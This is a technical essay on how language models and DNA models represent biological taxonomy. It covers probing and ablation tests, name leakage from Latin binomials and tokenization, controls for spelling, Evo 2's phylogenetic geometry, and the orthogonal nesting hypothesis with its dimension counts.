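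A successful edit does not show that the model normally relies on a direction. Adding a large vector at every layer can push the activation into a state that ordinary text never produces, and the model's response may reveal little about its usual computation. A complementary test is to remove the direction and see whether the answers get worse. *Refit the Probe* has the subtitle "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test", and its main title suggests an additional check. After removing a direction for Felidae, a researcher can train a new probe on the altered activations. If the new probe still recovers the family, the model may be able to recover it too, so unchanged answers would not show that the information was unnecessary.

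Burger, Hu and Le (2024), in *Beyond Individual Facts*, instead used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject's name with noise, restores the original activation at one place in the network, and measures how far the correct answer recovers. They tested GPT-2 XL, an older model, on more than 50,000 statements about organisms at eight ranks, from the American crow and the domestic dog up to Eukaryota, and traced only the 20 to 23 per cent that it completed correctly. For birds, the most important feed-forward layer (the part of each layer that processes every token separately) was layer 5 for the American crow, 4 for its genus, 16 for its family, 5 for its order and 15 for its class. Related groups had broadly similar patterns, but no rank was clearly tied to its own part of the network. Restoring an activation tests the model's own computation, unlike adding a vector. But it restores everything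 the activation holds about the crow, so it cannot show whether the model relied on the crow's family, its order or just its name.

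## When the name gives the answer away

The scientific name of a species includes its genus, so anyone who reads *Panthera tigris* can give the tiger's genus without knowing what a tiger is. The language models that Sun and colleagues tested did markedly better at the step from species to genus than at the steps just above it. Success that comes from the spelling of a name is called name leakage, and it can be mistaken for taxonomic knowledge at higher ranks too.

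### How taxonomists form names

A species name has two parts, the genus and an epithet such as *tigris*. If other *Panthera* species are in a probe's training set, the word *Panthera* is enough to place the tiger in its family, order and class. Suppose a genus has *m* species, and a researcher puts each species in the training set with probability *q*. The chance that a given test species has at least one member of its genus in training is

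1 − (1 − *q*)^(*m* − 1).

With *q* = 0.8, this probability is 80 per cent for a genus of two species, 96 per cent for three and 99.8 per cent for five. A table that matches each genus with its higher taxa would therefore correctly classify nearly every test species from a genus of five at all four ranks, without any other biological information.

Many higher taxa also take their names from a genus. Under the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature's *Article 29. Family-group names*, zoologists name an animal family by adding -idae to the stem of the name of one of its genera, the type genus. Felidae comes from *Felis*, the genus of the house cat, so *Felis catus* contains the stem of its family's name, but *Panthera tigris*, in the same family, does not. The stem can differ from the genus name, as when the mosquito genus *Culex* gives Culicidae. Each family has only one type genus,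 so on Sun and colleagues' counts, at most about 9.5 per cent of genera can reveal their family's name this way.

Botanists follow similar rules at more ranks. The International Association for Plant Taxonomy's *International Code of Nomenclature for algae, fungi, and plants* (2025) derives the family name Rosaceae from *Rosa* and the class name Pinopsida from *Pinus*. The Scots pine, *Pinus sylvestris*, is in the family Pinaceae, order Pinales and class Pinopsida, so its name contains the stem of all three. A rose's name contains the stem of its family and order but not of its class, Magnoliopsida. For bacteria and archaea, the *International Code of Nomenclature of Prokaryotes* (2025) now bases each class on a type genus rather than on an order.

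Not every group is named after a currently accepted genus. Cactaceae comes from *Cactus*, a genus name that botanists have since rejected in favour of *Mammillaria*. Content Manual, an Australian style guide, lists a few older family names that botanists still accept, such as Compositae for Asteraceae and Gramineae for Poaceae. Carnivora and Mammalia are descriptive names that contain no genus name.

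The endings of higher names often mark the rank, and sometimes the kingdom as well:

| Ending | In animals | In plants |
|---|---|---|
| -idae | Family (Felidae) | Subclass (Caryophyllidae) |
| -inae | Subfamily (Pantherinae) | Subtribe |
| -oidea, -oideae | -oidea: superfamily (Feloidea) | -oideae: subfamily (Asteroideae) |
| -iformes | Order of birds or fishes, by custom (Strigiformes, the owls) | Not used |
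| -aceae | Not used | Family (Rosaceae) |
| -ales | Not used | Order (Pinales) |
| -opsida | No fixed rank | Class (Pinopsida) |

A name's ending is only a clue to the taxon's rank and group. Bacteria also have families in -aceae and orders in -ales, such as Enterobacteriaceae and Enterobacterales, and so do fungi and algae. The plant meaning of -inae comes from IAPT's *CHAPTER III. Nomenclature of taxa according to their rank*, an older edition of the botanical rules. ICZN gives *Ranoidea* as an example of a frog genus whose name looks like that of a superfamily. The starfish class, Asteroidea, differs by one letter from Asteroideae, the subfamily of daisies and sunflowers.

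These endings belong to the names of higher taxa, so they don't appear in species names, and a probe with numeric labels doesn't use them. They matter when the test displays the taxon's name. If a multiple-choice question offers Felidae, Rosaceae and Carnivora as the tiger's family, a model can rule out two options from the endings alone. A fairer question would offer Felidae alongside other carnivoran families, such as Canidae and Ursidae.

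The ending of a genus name can also indicate which group the organism belongs to. Many rodent genera end in -mys, Greek for mouse, many fungal genera in -myces and many bacterial genera in -bacter. Because different genera share these endings, holding out whole genera doesn't remove the clue. The clue is sometimes misleading. For example, *Galemys* is a desman, an aquatic relative of the moles, not a rodent.

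### What the tokenizer does to a Latin name

Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up whole, while rare names stay in pieces that need not match their grammatical parts. "Felidae" might become "Fel" and "idae", or "F", "elid" and "ae". *Time Will Tell* (2024), a study of how token counts can expose private information, reports that tasks in poorly represented languages may need up to 13 times as many tokens as in English. That figure does not apply directly to Latin names, but they too are split into pieces because they are rare in the tokenizer's sample.

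In most current models, later tokens do not affect the activations of earlier ones. "Panthera leo" and "Panthera tigris" therefore have identical activations at the end of "Panthera", at every layer, if the same words come before them. A probe trained on the lion's activation there would get the same vector for the tiger, so testing it on the tiger would not show whether it generalizes to an unseen species. Reading the last token of the epithet instead avoids this duplication, but attention can still copy information about the genus to that position.

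Splitting names into tokens can also hide a link that a human reader would notice. If *Felis* is a single token and "Felidae" splits into "Fel" and "idae", the two names share no token, and the model must learn their connection from text. Conversely, if "idae" is a token, it contributes to the representation of every animal family whose name contains it. Sakata and colleagues average over the tokens of a parent's name, so for Linnaean families their averages would include a common element that reflects only the ending.

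Some models may track such endings. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features found inside language models, lists one in Google's Gemma 2 27B labelled "scientific taxonomies: -idae, -iformes". Another language model wrote this label, and two other automatic labels for the same feature mention taxonomic names in general. The feature is weak evidence, because its entry displays no example activations and the tokens it most promotes include "Bitcoin" and "Tuesday".

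### Names that mislead

Animals and plants are named under separate codes, so an animal genus and a plant genus can have the same name. *Morus bassanus* is the northern gannet, a seabird, and *Morus alba* is the white mulberry. Wheatears and water dropworts share the genus name *Oenanthe*, and the dunnock and the plant self-heal share *Prunella*. If the preceding text is identical, the gannet and the mulberry have the same activation at the end of "Morus", so a probe there must assign them to the same kingdom and get one wrong. If a probe on the last token of the epithet gets both right, it must be using more than the genus name.

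*Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (2021) describes a similar confusion outside biology. GPT-3 completed "Turing was a famous" with "mathematician" but also with "computer" and "code", which belong to other entities with Turing in their name. An activation for "Morus" might likewise mix the bird and the tree. This would mean only that the prompt didn't specify the organism, not that the model lacks either fact.

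Some common names are plainly misleading. A starfish is an echinoderm, like a sea urchin, and a guinea pig is a rodent. The guinea pig's Latin name, *Cavia porcellus*, only partly helps, because *Cavia* points to the correct family, Caviidae, but *porcellus* means "little pig". A probe that relied on the words in these names would place a starfish with the fishes and a guinea pig with the pigs. Correct answers for both are evidence that the probe doesn't do this, but many books point out that starfish are not fish, so success on such famous cases is weak evidence that the probe would place an obscure beetle correctly.

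Reclassified species give researchers two names for one organism. The tomato is *Solanum lycopersicum*, but many older texts call it *Lycopersicon esculentum*. Its family name, Solanaceae, shares a stem with the first name but not the second. If a model associates both names with the same plant, a family probe should predict the same family for each, and a genus probe might predict *Solanum* for the older name. Linnaeus named the raccoon *Ursus lotor*, placing it in the bear genus, but it is now *Procyon lotor*, in the family Procyonidae. Given the old name, a probe that relies on the genus name would predict the bear family. The same mistake might occur if *Ursus lotor* was rare in the model's training data, so this test works best with old names that were once widely used.

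### Controls for spelling

An earlier test of factual knowledge had the same problem. *E-BERT* (2019) found that BERT, a Google language model, guessed people's native languages from their names even when the guess had no factual basis. To measure the effect, the study removed questions in which the name hinted at the answer. One filter looked for strings shared by the name and the answer. Another asked BERT about each part of a person's name separately. If BERT answered that "Jean" or "Marais" was a common French name, the study dropped the question about the actor Jean Marais's native language, because BERT could have answered it correctly without knowing anything about him.

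*A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) compares scores before and after this removal. On the larger set of questions, T-REx, six models lost 21 to 33 per cent of their original scores. One model, CoLAKE, fell from 28.8 to 20.4. On another set, Google-RE, the losses were 44 to 55 per cent. Some of the drop may have other causes, because people with unhelpful names could also be less typical or less famous.

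A taxonomic version could first remove species whose family is named after their genus. It could then pair each remaining genus with an invented epithet, ask the model for the family, and set aside species for which the model still answers correctly. The five controls below allow a finer comparison. No published study seems to have applied them to probes for the main NCBI ranks, so the results given for them are predictions.

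| Control | If spelling explains the probe's success | If the model has learned about the organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on letter sequences | About as accurate as the probe | Clearly worse, especially for unseen genera |
| Same model with random weights | Probe loses little accuracy | Probe loses much of its accuracy |
| Common names only | Accuracy drops to what the words themselves reveal, and starfish become fishes | Accuracy stays high for well-known organisms |
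| Epithet without its genus | Accuracy drops to that of a letter classifier on epithets | Accuracy stays higher for distinctive epithets |
| Invented names with real endings | Predictions match those for real names with the same endings | Real names get the right taxon even where the ending misleads |

The letter classifier is the easiest to run. A researcher counts every run of, say, two to five letters in each name and trains a linear classifier on the counts, using the same split of organisms as the probe. A second classifier trained on token counts is also useful, because the language model receives tokens rather than letters. The researcher should then test both classifiers on misleading names. If the letter classifier puts *Galemys* with the rodents and the probe puts it with the moles, the probe has used something other than the ending. Accuracy on the names that the letter classifier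 gets wrong is therefore more informative than the overall average.

A linear probe can do surprisingly well on an untrained model. Random weights still give every token its own vector, and random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so the probe can easily tell them apart. If the probe's training data includes other *Panthera* species, the untrained model's activations could be enough to classify the tiger. For unseen genera, the probe could use only shared fragments such as "mys".

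Common names omit the Latin genus name but often contain a word that identifies the group. "Tiger beetle" reveals the order, and "white oak" reveals the genus. A stricter test would use names such as "dunnock" and "wombat", which contain no such word. It would still leave out most species in the NCBI database, because few have an English name.

Even without the genus, an epithet can hint at the organism. Inoshita, Sugeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the Automated Labeling Method for Taxonomic Nomenclature*, note that epithets often reflect an organism's form, ecology, distribution or cultural background. The polar bear's *maritimus*, for example, suggests the sea. An epithet that is an adjective also agrees with the genus in grammatical gender, which gives a small further clue. But *vulgaris* means "common" and belongs to an octopus, a squirrel and the beet, so that word alone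 can't identify the organism. A model therefore shouldn't be faulted for failing on reused epithets, and its success on distinctive ones could come from the epithet's meaning.

Results on invented names need careful interpretation too. A zoologist who met the made-up name *Panthera velinensis* would also guess that it was a cat, so a probe that answers Felidae has not made an error. Its score on the invented name shows how much of its score on the tiger could come from the name alone. For an invented genus such as *Trovamys*, a probe might answer "rodent" because of the ending. Suppose it did so as confidently as for real rodent genera, and also wrongly called *Galemys* a rodent. The simplest explanation would then be that it had recovered a naming habit, which a model can learn from text and which is real knowledge about names rather than about animals.

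The random-family control described earlier measures how much of the result recognising the genus can explain. The letter classifier and the untrained model test whether that recognition required any training on text.

### Evo 2 and the tree of bacteria

Models that process DNA avoid the problem of names, at least in their inputs. The best known is Evo 2, described in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, led its development and trained it on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs to predict the next letter of a sequence.

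In *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025), Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, examined whether Evo 2's activations reflect how closely bacteria are related. The researchers used more than 2,400 species from GTDB and measured the evolutionary distance between two species by adding up the lengths of the branches that connect them in GTDB's tree. Those lengths reflect mutational differences in 120 marker genes.

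Similar DNA would produce similar activations whatever the model had learned, so giving Evo 2 the same gene from every species could have measured only sequence similarity. The researchers instead sampled regions of 4,000 base pairs at random and independently for each species, covering about 5 per cent of its genome. They took activations from layer 24 of 32, where probes for taxa had worked best, and averaged them over the second half of each region, so that the model had at least 2,000 base pairs of context. This gave one vector per species.

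Next, they linked each species to the 27 others whose vectors were closest to its own in angle, 27 being the smallest number that connected all the species. They measured the distance between two species by adding up the angles along the shortest path through these links. This distance rose roughly linearly with evolutionary distance, except at the largest distances. Nearly all of those involved Mycoplasmatales, an order of bacteria with no cell walls and much reduced genomes. The species thus lie on a curved surface, or manifold, and distance along it reflects how closely they are related.

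A linear method may still work. Goodfire also trained a linear map from the activations to a ten-dimensional space, with the aim of making the similarity between two species match their evolutionary distance. The correlation was 0.98 on the training species, and the ten dimensions captured about 70 per cent of the variance. Goodfire describes the overall layout as a flat structure with additional curvature.

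The choice of test species mattered here as well. The correlation dropped to about 0.9 when the researchers held out whole clades, but stayed close to the training value on a test set that did not separate clades. They suggest this may be because each clade has its own direction, which the map cannot learn to ignore without training on that clade.

#### Lineage tags in the training data

Evo 2's training data contained lineage names as well as DNA, so we can't conclude that the model recovered the tree from DNA alone. Arc Institute's *OpenGenome2*, the public page for the dataset, lists no tagged data in the first phase of training. In the second phase, which trained the model to handle longer sequences, tagged data from GTDB and a plasmid database had a sampling weight of 24 per cent. The tag for *Escherichia coli* gives its domain, phylum, class, order, family, genus and species. In the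 long bacterial sequences, a tag recurs about every 131,000 base pairs.

The developers excluded the tags from the training loss, so Evo 2 never had to predict them. But it received them as input and could have learned which DNA tends to follow which lineage. Goodfire used samples of genomic DNA and does not discuss the tags. The tags are unlikely to have revealed the answer during the test, but they could have shaped the representation during training. The developers also have a version from before the second phase, and repeating the analysis on it would show whether the layout depends on the tags.

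*Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome* (Wu, 2026) reports a strong linear correspondence between Evo 2's vectors and those of a second DNA model, GenomeOcean, which was trained on DNA from environmental samples. Such DNA often comes from organisms that nobody has identified, so lineage tags are a less likely source of the common structure. This evidence is indirect, and both models could still be responding to the same simple statistics of DNA.

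#### The objection from sequence similarity

A commenter in an online forum argued that the result doesn't require an understanding of evolution, because related species have similar DNA and a model can be expected to give similar DNA similar vectors. If evolution only changed single letters, one could represent a genome by four numbers per position, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. The squared distance between two genomes' vectors would then be twice the number of positions at which they differ. These vectors would track relatedness well without any training.

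Sampling random regions blocks this version of the argument, because the regions from different species no longer line up. A second commenter pointed out that random sampling doesn't remove traits of the whole genome, such as the proportion of the letters G and C or the frequency of short combinations of letters. Related species resemble each other in these traits too, and averaging over many regions preserves them.

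Goodfire's own results support this objection. A standard machine-learning model predicted the positions of species in the ten-dimensional space from the frequencies of combinations of up to four letters, with a correlation of about 0.9. Goodfire compares these frequencies to an author's style and suggests that Evo 2 infers the species from them to improve its predictions. That is plausible, but the activations may not contain any more about the tree than the frequencies do. There are only 340 such combinations (4 + 16 + 64 + 256), so a researcher could build the DNA equivalent of the letter classifier by training the same ten-dimensional map directly on their frequencies. If that map also reached about 0.9 on held-out clades, Evo 2 would have added little.

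The first commenter also doubted that the small number of dimensions means much, since even random projections roughly preserve distances. But a random projection to ten dimensions typically changes a squared distance by about √(2/10), or 45 per cent, so a correlation of 0.98 is better than one would expect from chance. Still, Goodfire trained the map to match the distances, so its success shows that relatedness is easy to recover linearly, not that the model uses it in its computation.

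### Other sequence models

*From k-mers to Genomic Foundation Models* did compare DNA models with such frequencies, for combinations of up to six letters. Its classifiers predicted every rank, domain through species, using COX1, a mitochondrial gene that biologists often use to identify animals. Their ability to separate the finer ranks depended mainly on the length of the DNA patterns that the tokenizer captured. As with Latin names, part of what looks like a property of the model comes from how its input is split into tokens.

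The next result concerns the layout of the vectors. *On the Impact of Embedding Anisotropy in Genomic Language Models* took vectors from the DNA model DNABERT-2 for the 16S rRNA gene, a standard marker for bacteria. The vectors varied far more in some directions than in others, so a few directions dominated the distances between them. Whitening corrects this by replacing each vector *x* with

*x*′ = Σ^(−1/2)(*x* − *μ*),

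where *μ* is the average vector and Σ the covariance matrix, so that every direction has the same variance. Classification by distance then improved, particularly at finer ranks. Some of the information about deep ranks was evidently present in directions with little variance, where a plain distance almost ignored it. A linear probe can give those directions more weight by itself, although a strong penalty on large weights would make this harder.

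Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, worked with NCBI labels and fine-tuned a small DNA model, with 50 million parameters, on sequences of 1,500 base pairs. Three linear layers predicted the superkingdom, phylum and genus:

| Rank | Number of taxa | Chance | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superkingdom | 4 | 25% | 99.05% |
| Phylum | 55 | 1.8% | 97.39% |
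| Genus | 1,878 | 0.05% | 71.65% |

When rescaled to account for chance, these averages over taxa are 98.7, 97.3 and 71.6 per cent, so the lower odds of guessing correctly among more genera do not alone explain the drop. Genera are still harder to tell apart because they are more numerous and more closely related, and a fragment of 1,500 base pairs may not always contain enough information to identify one.

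Fine-tuning changed the whole model to fit the labels, so this is not a probe of what the model had learned beforehand. The test set also contained the same genera as the training set, so success at phylum rank may not carry over to unseen genera. Berman and colleagues also count 1,573 distinct taxonomy numbers but 1,878 genera, which is puzzling because each number should belong to at most one genus.

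Protein models process chains of amino acids, which also contain no species names. *TaxEmbed* reports that taxonomy and protein function occupy linearly separable subspaces in one such model, so researchers can remove the taxonomic part and leave function largely intact. The taxonomic vectors come from the NCBI tree, so the result shows that a linear method can match protein vectors to a tree the researchers supplied.

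### What DNA models can show about text models

Related species inherit similar DNA from a common ancestor, so the input to a DNA model already reflects the tree. In text, by contrast, the lion and the tiger appear in similar sentences because people write similar things about them, and often because their scientific names both contain *Panthera*. Results from the DNA model Evo 2 therefore don't show whether a text model represents the cat family, or whether its training text contained enough about a rare beetle.

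It does show that a network trained mainly to predict the next token can represent how closely thousands of species are related, in a form that a linear map can recover. The drop at genus rank in Berman and colleagues' classifier also shows that deep ranks can be hard even when names and their frequency in text play no part. A similar drop in a text model would therefore not prove that the model was trained on too little text about the organisms.

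## Orthogonal nesting and the room it needs

Orthogonal nesting is the hypothesis that a taxon's vector equals its parent's vector plus a step at right angles to the parent's vector. A probe that recovers an organism's family does not establish this, because it can succeed even if the vectors for different families have no particular arrangement. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) derives the hypothesis from assumptions about how a model's vectors affect its next word. The paper tests it on WordNet words in the open models Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, but not on NCBI taxa.

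### Concept vectors

The theory concerns the last step of the model, where the final activation meets the unembedding. Let *ℓ* be the activation for some context and *g*(*y*) the unembedding vector of the word *y*, both in coordinates explained below. The score of each word is *ℓ · g*(*y*), so under the softmax function the log odds between two words are

log [*P*(*y*₁) / *P*(*y*₀)] = *ℓ* · (*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₀)).

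Adding a vector *v* to *ℓ* changes the log odds of *y*₁ over *y*₀ by *v* · (*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₀)), whatever the context. Adding *v* therefore affects the next-word probabilities only through the inner products of *v* with the word vectors.

Park and colleagues use this to define a vector for a concept such as Carnivora. They start from the set of words that name carnivorans, such as "tiger", "dog" and "bear". Adding the vector must make these words more likely relative to all others, without changing the odds between two carnivorans, such as "tiger" and "dog", or between two other words, such as "salmon" and "lamp". It also must not affect unrelated matters, such as whether the next word is English or French.

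It follows that the concept vector has the same inner product with every word in the set, and a single lower value with every word outside it. A suitable choice of origin makes the lower value zero. Park and colleagues then fix the vector's length so that, for a taxon *w*,

*v*(*w*) · *g*(*y*) = ‖*v*(*w*)‖² if *y* belongs to *w*, and 0 if it does not.

Fixing the length matters because nesting involves adding and subtracting vectors, which requires lengths as well as directions. The condition is very strict, since it requires the panda to be exactly as much a carnivoran as the tiger. Park and colleagues predict only that the values will cluster around two levels, and do not expect training to meet the condition itself.

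### The causal inner product

A model's predictions do not determine the angles between its vectors. Let *λ*(*x*) be the original activation for context *x* and *γ*(*y*) the original unembedding vector of word *y*. For any invertible matrix *A* and any fixed vector *γ*₀, one can define

*g*(*y*) = *A*(*γ*(*y*) − *γ*₀) and *ℓ*(*x*) = *A*⁻ᵀ*λ*(*x*).

The two uses of *A* cancel in the inner product, and subtracting *γ*₀ lowers every word's score by the same amount. The model's probabilities therefore stay the same, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, but the angles can change a great deal.

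The table describes an invented model with three words and two-dimensional vectors. It gives the word vectors before and after a change of coordinates that subtracts each vector's second number from its first. It also gives the concept vectors that satisfy the conditions above.

| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| "lamp" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| "dog" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "cat" | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
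| Carnivora vector | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| Felidae vector | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Step from Carnivora to Felidae | (−1, 1) | (−½, ½) |
| Angle between Carnivora vector and step | 135° | 90° |

The model makes the same predictions in both columns, but only the second shows orthogonal nesting. A right angle therefore means little unless the researcher specifies the coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the more general point that the idea that models represent concepts linearly is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same.

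Park and colleagues take this choice from an earlier paper, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. In it, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) looked for an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles, which they call the causal inner product. For example, a writer can change a word's language without changing the sex of the person it refers to, so the step from "king" to "queen" should be orthogonal to the step from "king" to "roi". Under this inner product, the direction that changes a concept when added to an activation is also the same as the difference between the corresponding word vectors.

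To estimate it, Park, Choe and Veitch use *γ*ᵀ Cov(*γ*)⁻¹ *γ*′ as the inner product of two unembedding vectors *γ* and *γ*′, where Cov(*γ*) is the covariance matrix over the vocabulary. This is equivalent to whitening, which helped with the DNA vectors from DNABERT-2.

For any *d* linearly independent vectors in a *d*-dimensional space, some matrix *A* makes them orthogonal, so a researcher who chose *A* with the taxonomy in view could produce right angles. Whitening avoids this problem because it uses the whole vocabulary and no taxonomic labels, but it is only an estimate. On the three invented words, it reduces the angle from 135 to 120 degrees, which is closer to a right angle but still well short of nesting. Three words are too few to judge the method, but they show that it doesn't create nesting automatically.

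### Why the step should be at right angles

Take Carnivora as the parent and Felidae as the child. The step between them is *v*(Felidae) − *v*(Carnivora), and its inner product with a word vector can take three values:

- ‖*v*(Felidae)‖² − ‖*v*(Carnivora)‖² for a cat;
- −‖*v*(Carnivora)‖² for any other carnivoran;
- 0 for everything else.

Adding the step to an activation thus makes cats more likely relative to other carnivorans. The step represents the contrast between being a cat and being some other carnivoran. By definition, adding the Carnivora vector must leave that contrast alone, since both sides of it are carnivorans. Under the causal inner product, a vector that has no effect on a contrast is at right angles to the contrast's own vector, so

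*v*(Carnivora) · (*v*(Felidae) − *v*(Carnivora)) = 0.

The last part of the argument depends on the inner product, not on the model's behaviour. In the original coordinates of the invented model, adding the Carnivora vector does not change the odds between "cat" and "dog", yet the angle is 135 degrees.

Two results follow with a little algebra. The inner product of a parent and any descendant equals the parent's squared length, so by Pythagoras' theorem

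‖*v*(Felidae)‖² = ‖*v*(Carnivora)‖² + ‖step‖².

Vectors therefore get longer towards the bottom of the tree. Successive steps are also orthogonal. For example, the inner product of the steps from Mammalia to Carnivora and from Carnivora to Felidae expands to ‖*v*(Carnivora)‖² − ‖*v*(Carnivora)‖² − ‖*v*(Mammalia)‖² + ‖*v*(Mammalia)‖², which is zero.

### Sibling taxa as corners of a simplex

Park and colleagues also derive an arrangement for the vectors of sibling groups, such as the families of one order. Suppose the vectors for Canidae, Felidae and Ursidae lay on a line in that order. Moving towards Ursidae would favour bears over cats, but also cats over dogs. No movement along the line could make cats more likely without changing the odds between dogs and bears.

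This becomes possible if the three vectors form a triangle, because the researcher can then move towards the Felidae corner at right angles to the side that joins the other two. Four families need a tetrahedron, and *k* families need a simplex, a shape with *k* corners in *k* − 1 dimensions. The simplex need not be regular, so the argument does not fix the angles between sibling steps.

The argument assumes that for any combination of probabilities across the siblings, some context can make the model assign it. This is plausible for cats, dogs and bears, but much less so for a hundred obscure beetle families, whose names the model may hardly distinguish.

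### Whether a family can change while its order stays fixed

Replacing a cat with a dog changes the family but not the order, while replacing it with a horse changes both. No replacement can change the order and keep the family, because every animal in Felidae is also in Carnivora. Order and family are therefore not independent in the way that sex and language are. Park and colleagues extend their definition to handle this. They argue that if a direction for "animal" also made mammals more likely than birds, it would mix two concepts and would not really be a direction for "animal".

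That definition of a pure direction is reasonable, but it does not show that a model has one. The theorem about right angles assumes that the vectors exist. A model trained on text may not need them, because text that suggests a carnivoran usually also suggests which kind. A sentence about a predator stalking a deer makes "tiger" more likely than "panda", and one about a vet's waiting room favours "dog" and "cat". A model can predict both sentences well without any direction that raises the probability of all carnivorans equally.

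Researchers who estimate such a direction also have to separate a taxon from its usual traits, since "tiger" and "dog" differ in domestication as well as in family.

The strict definition also constrains the origin, because it requires the inner product to be zero for every word outside a taxon. Park and colleagues prove that in *d* dimensions, one origin can satisfy this for *d* taxa whose directions are linearly independent. With more taxa than dimensions, the remaining conditions may conflict.

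The derivation also applies only to the final layer and to single-token words, which excludes names such as "Panthera tigris". Park and colleagues describe the geometry of the internal layers as an open question. Sakata and colleagues developed their method partly to avoid both restrictions.

#### Right angles from word statistics

A model might come close to this geometry simply because of which words occur together in text. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words near each other in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. They study word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on such co-occurrences. For an idealised tree with two branches at every node, they prove that the directions of greatest variation separate broad branches, such as animals and plants, while weaker directions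 separate finer ones, such as birds and fish.

We can check which right angles follow in their example of organisms. In the fitted model, the inner product of two words' vectors is 1.967 × e^(−1.235*d*), where *d* is the number of links between the words in the tree. "Animal" is one link from both "bird" and "fish", so its inner product with each is 0.57. The vector for "animal" is therefore exactly orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "fish", as Park and colleagues predict for siblings.

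But "animal" is not orthogonal to the step from "animal" to "bird". Its inner product with itself is 1.97, which gives a cosine of about −0.60 with the step. If the average of "bird" and "fish" represents animals instead, the steps to both are exactly orthogonal to it, because the two word vectors have the same length. Orthogonality therefore depends on whether the parent's vector comes from its own name, as in Linear Hierarchical Encoding, or from its members, as in the method of Park and colleagues. Symmetrical word statistics can produce some of the predicted right angles without any mechanism for hierarchy.

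### A worked lineage

Suppose that the step to the tiger's class has length 2, the step to its order 1.5, the step to its family 1 and the step to its genus 0.5, all at right angles. The squared length of the vector for *Panthera* is then

2² + 1.5² + 1² + 0.5² = 7.5.

Suppose also that other lineages have steps of the same lengths, and that steps to different taxa are orthogonal. The inner product of two animals is then the sum of the squared lengths of the steps they share. Each species may also have a step of its own, which does not affect these inner products.

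| Compared with the tiger | Lowest shared taxon | Inner product | Cosine between genus vectors | Distance between genus vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | *Panthera* | 7.5 | 1 | 0 |
| House cat | Felidae | 7.25 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Dog | Carnivora | 6.25 | 0.83 | 1.58 |
| Horse | Mammalia | 4 | 0.53 | 2.65 |

The geometry reproduces the order of relatedness, but most of the similarity comes from the top of the tree. The tiger's inner product with the lion is only 3 per cent higher than its inner product with the house cat. The vectors for *Panthera* and *Felis* are each 0.35 from the midpoint between them, while two class vectors with steps of length 2 are each 1.41 from theirs. An error of 0.5 towards the other vector would therefore change the predicted genus but not the predicted class.

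The lengths are invented, and the theory of Park and colleagues does not require steps to shrink. Nava and Wyart's result gives some reason to expect shrinking, since the finer splits in their model have less variance. The example also assumes that sibling steps are orthogonal, which is not part of the theory. If an order had three families arranged evenly around it, their steps would have a cosine of −½ with each other, and the inner product of the tiger and the dog would be 5.75.

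The Canidae vector in the example conflicts with the strict definition. This vector, the sum of the class, order and family steps, has an inner product of 6.25 with the tiger and 0 with a salmon. The definition requires both values to be zero, since neither animal is a dog. Adding the vector would therefore make "tiger" more likely than "salmon". The family step alone meets the requirement, with an inner product of 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else. Park and colleagues likewise suggest that tools for finding concepts inside models should look for the steps, because the full vectors for related concepts are nearly parallel and hard to separate.

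### Counting dimensions

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* vectors at right angles to one another. With the NCBI level sizes that Sun and colleagues counted, one direction for every taxon down to order would take

53 + 309 + 514 + 1,859 = 2,735

dimensions. These fit in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B but not in the 2,048 of Gemma 2B. Adding the 10,215 families brings the total to 12,950, more than three times the width of the Llama model. With genera, it is 120,565.

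If siblings sit evenly around their parent, *k* siblings need only *k* − 1 new directions. When every parent has at least one child at the next rank, the total number of directions falls to the number of taxa at the lowest rank, which is 1,859 if the tree stops at order and 10,215 if it stops at family. The tree down to order would then fit in Gemma 2B, but the tree down to family would still be far too large for either model. Reusing the same directions in different branches would reduce the total further, but the strict definition rules this out, because adding the vector for a cat family must not affect the odds between two families of palms.

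The counts may overstate the room needed, because a model needs no room for families it never learned. They may also understate it, because they leave out the intermediate clades and everything a model represents besides taxonomy. Either way, a model of this size cannot have exact right angles throughout the NCBI tree below the rank of order, so the hypothesis can hold only for part of the tree or as an approximation.

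### The Welch bound

An approximation turns out to need much less room. The Welch bound gives the smallest possible value of the largest cosine, ignoring sign, among *N* vectors in *d* dimensions:

largest cosine ≥ √[(*N* − *d*) / (*d*(*N* − 1))], for *N* > *d*.

For the 12,950 taxa down to family in 4,096 dimensions, this comes to √(8,854 / (4,096 × 12,949)), or about 0.013, which corresponds to an angle of 89.3 degrees. The table also includes a space of 200 dimensions, the middle of the 150 to 250 range where Sakata and colleagues got their best results.

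| Taxa included | Number | 4,096 dimensions | 2,048 dimensions | 200 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down to order | 2,735 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.068 |
| Down to family | 12,950 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.070 |
| Down to genus | 120,565 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.071 |

Adding more than 100,000 genera hardly changes the figures. The bound approaches 1/√*d* when the vectors far outnumber the dimensions (*A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, 2026), so it depends almost entirely on the number of dimensions.

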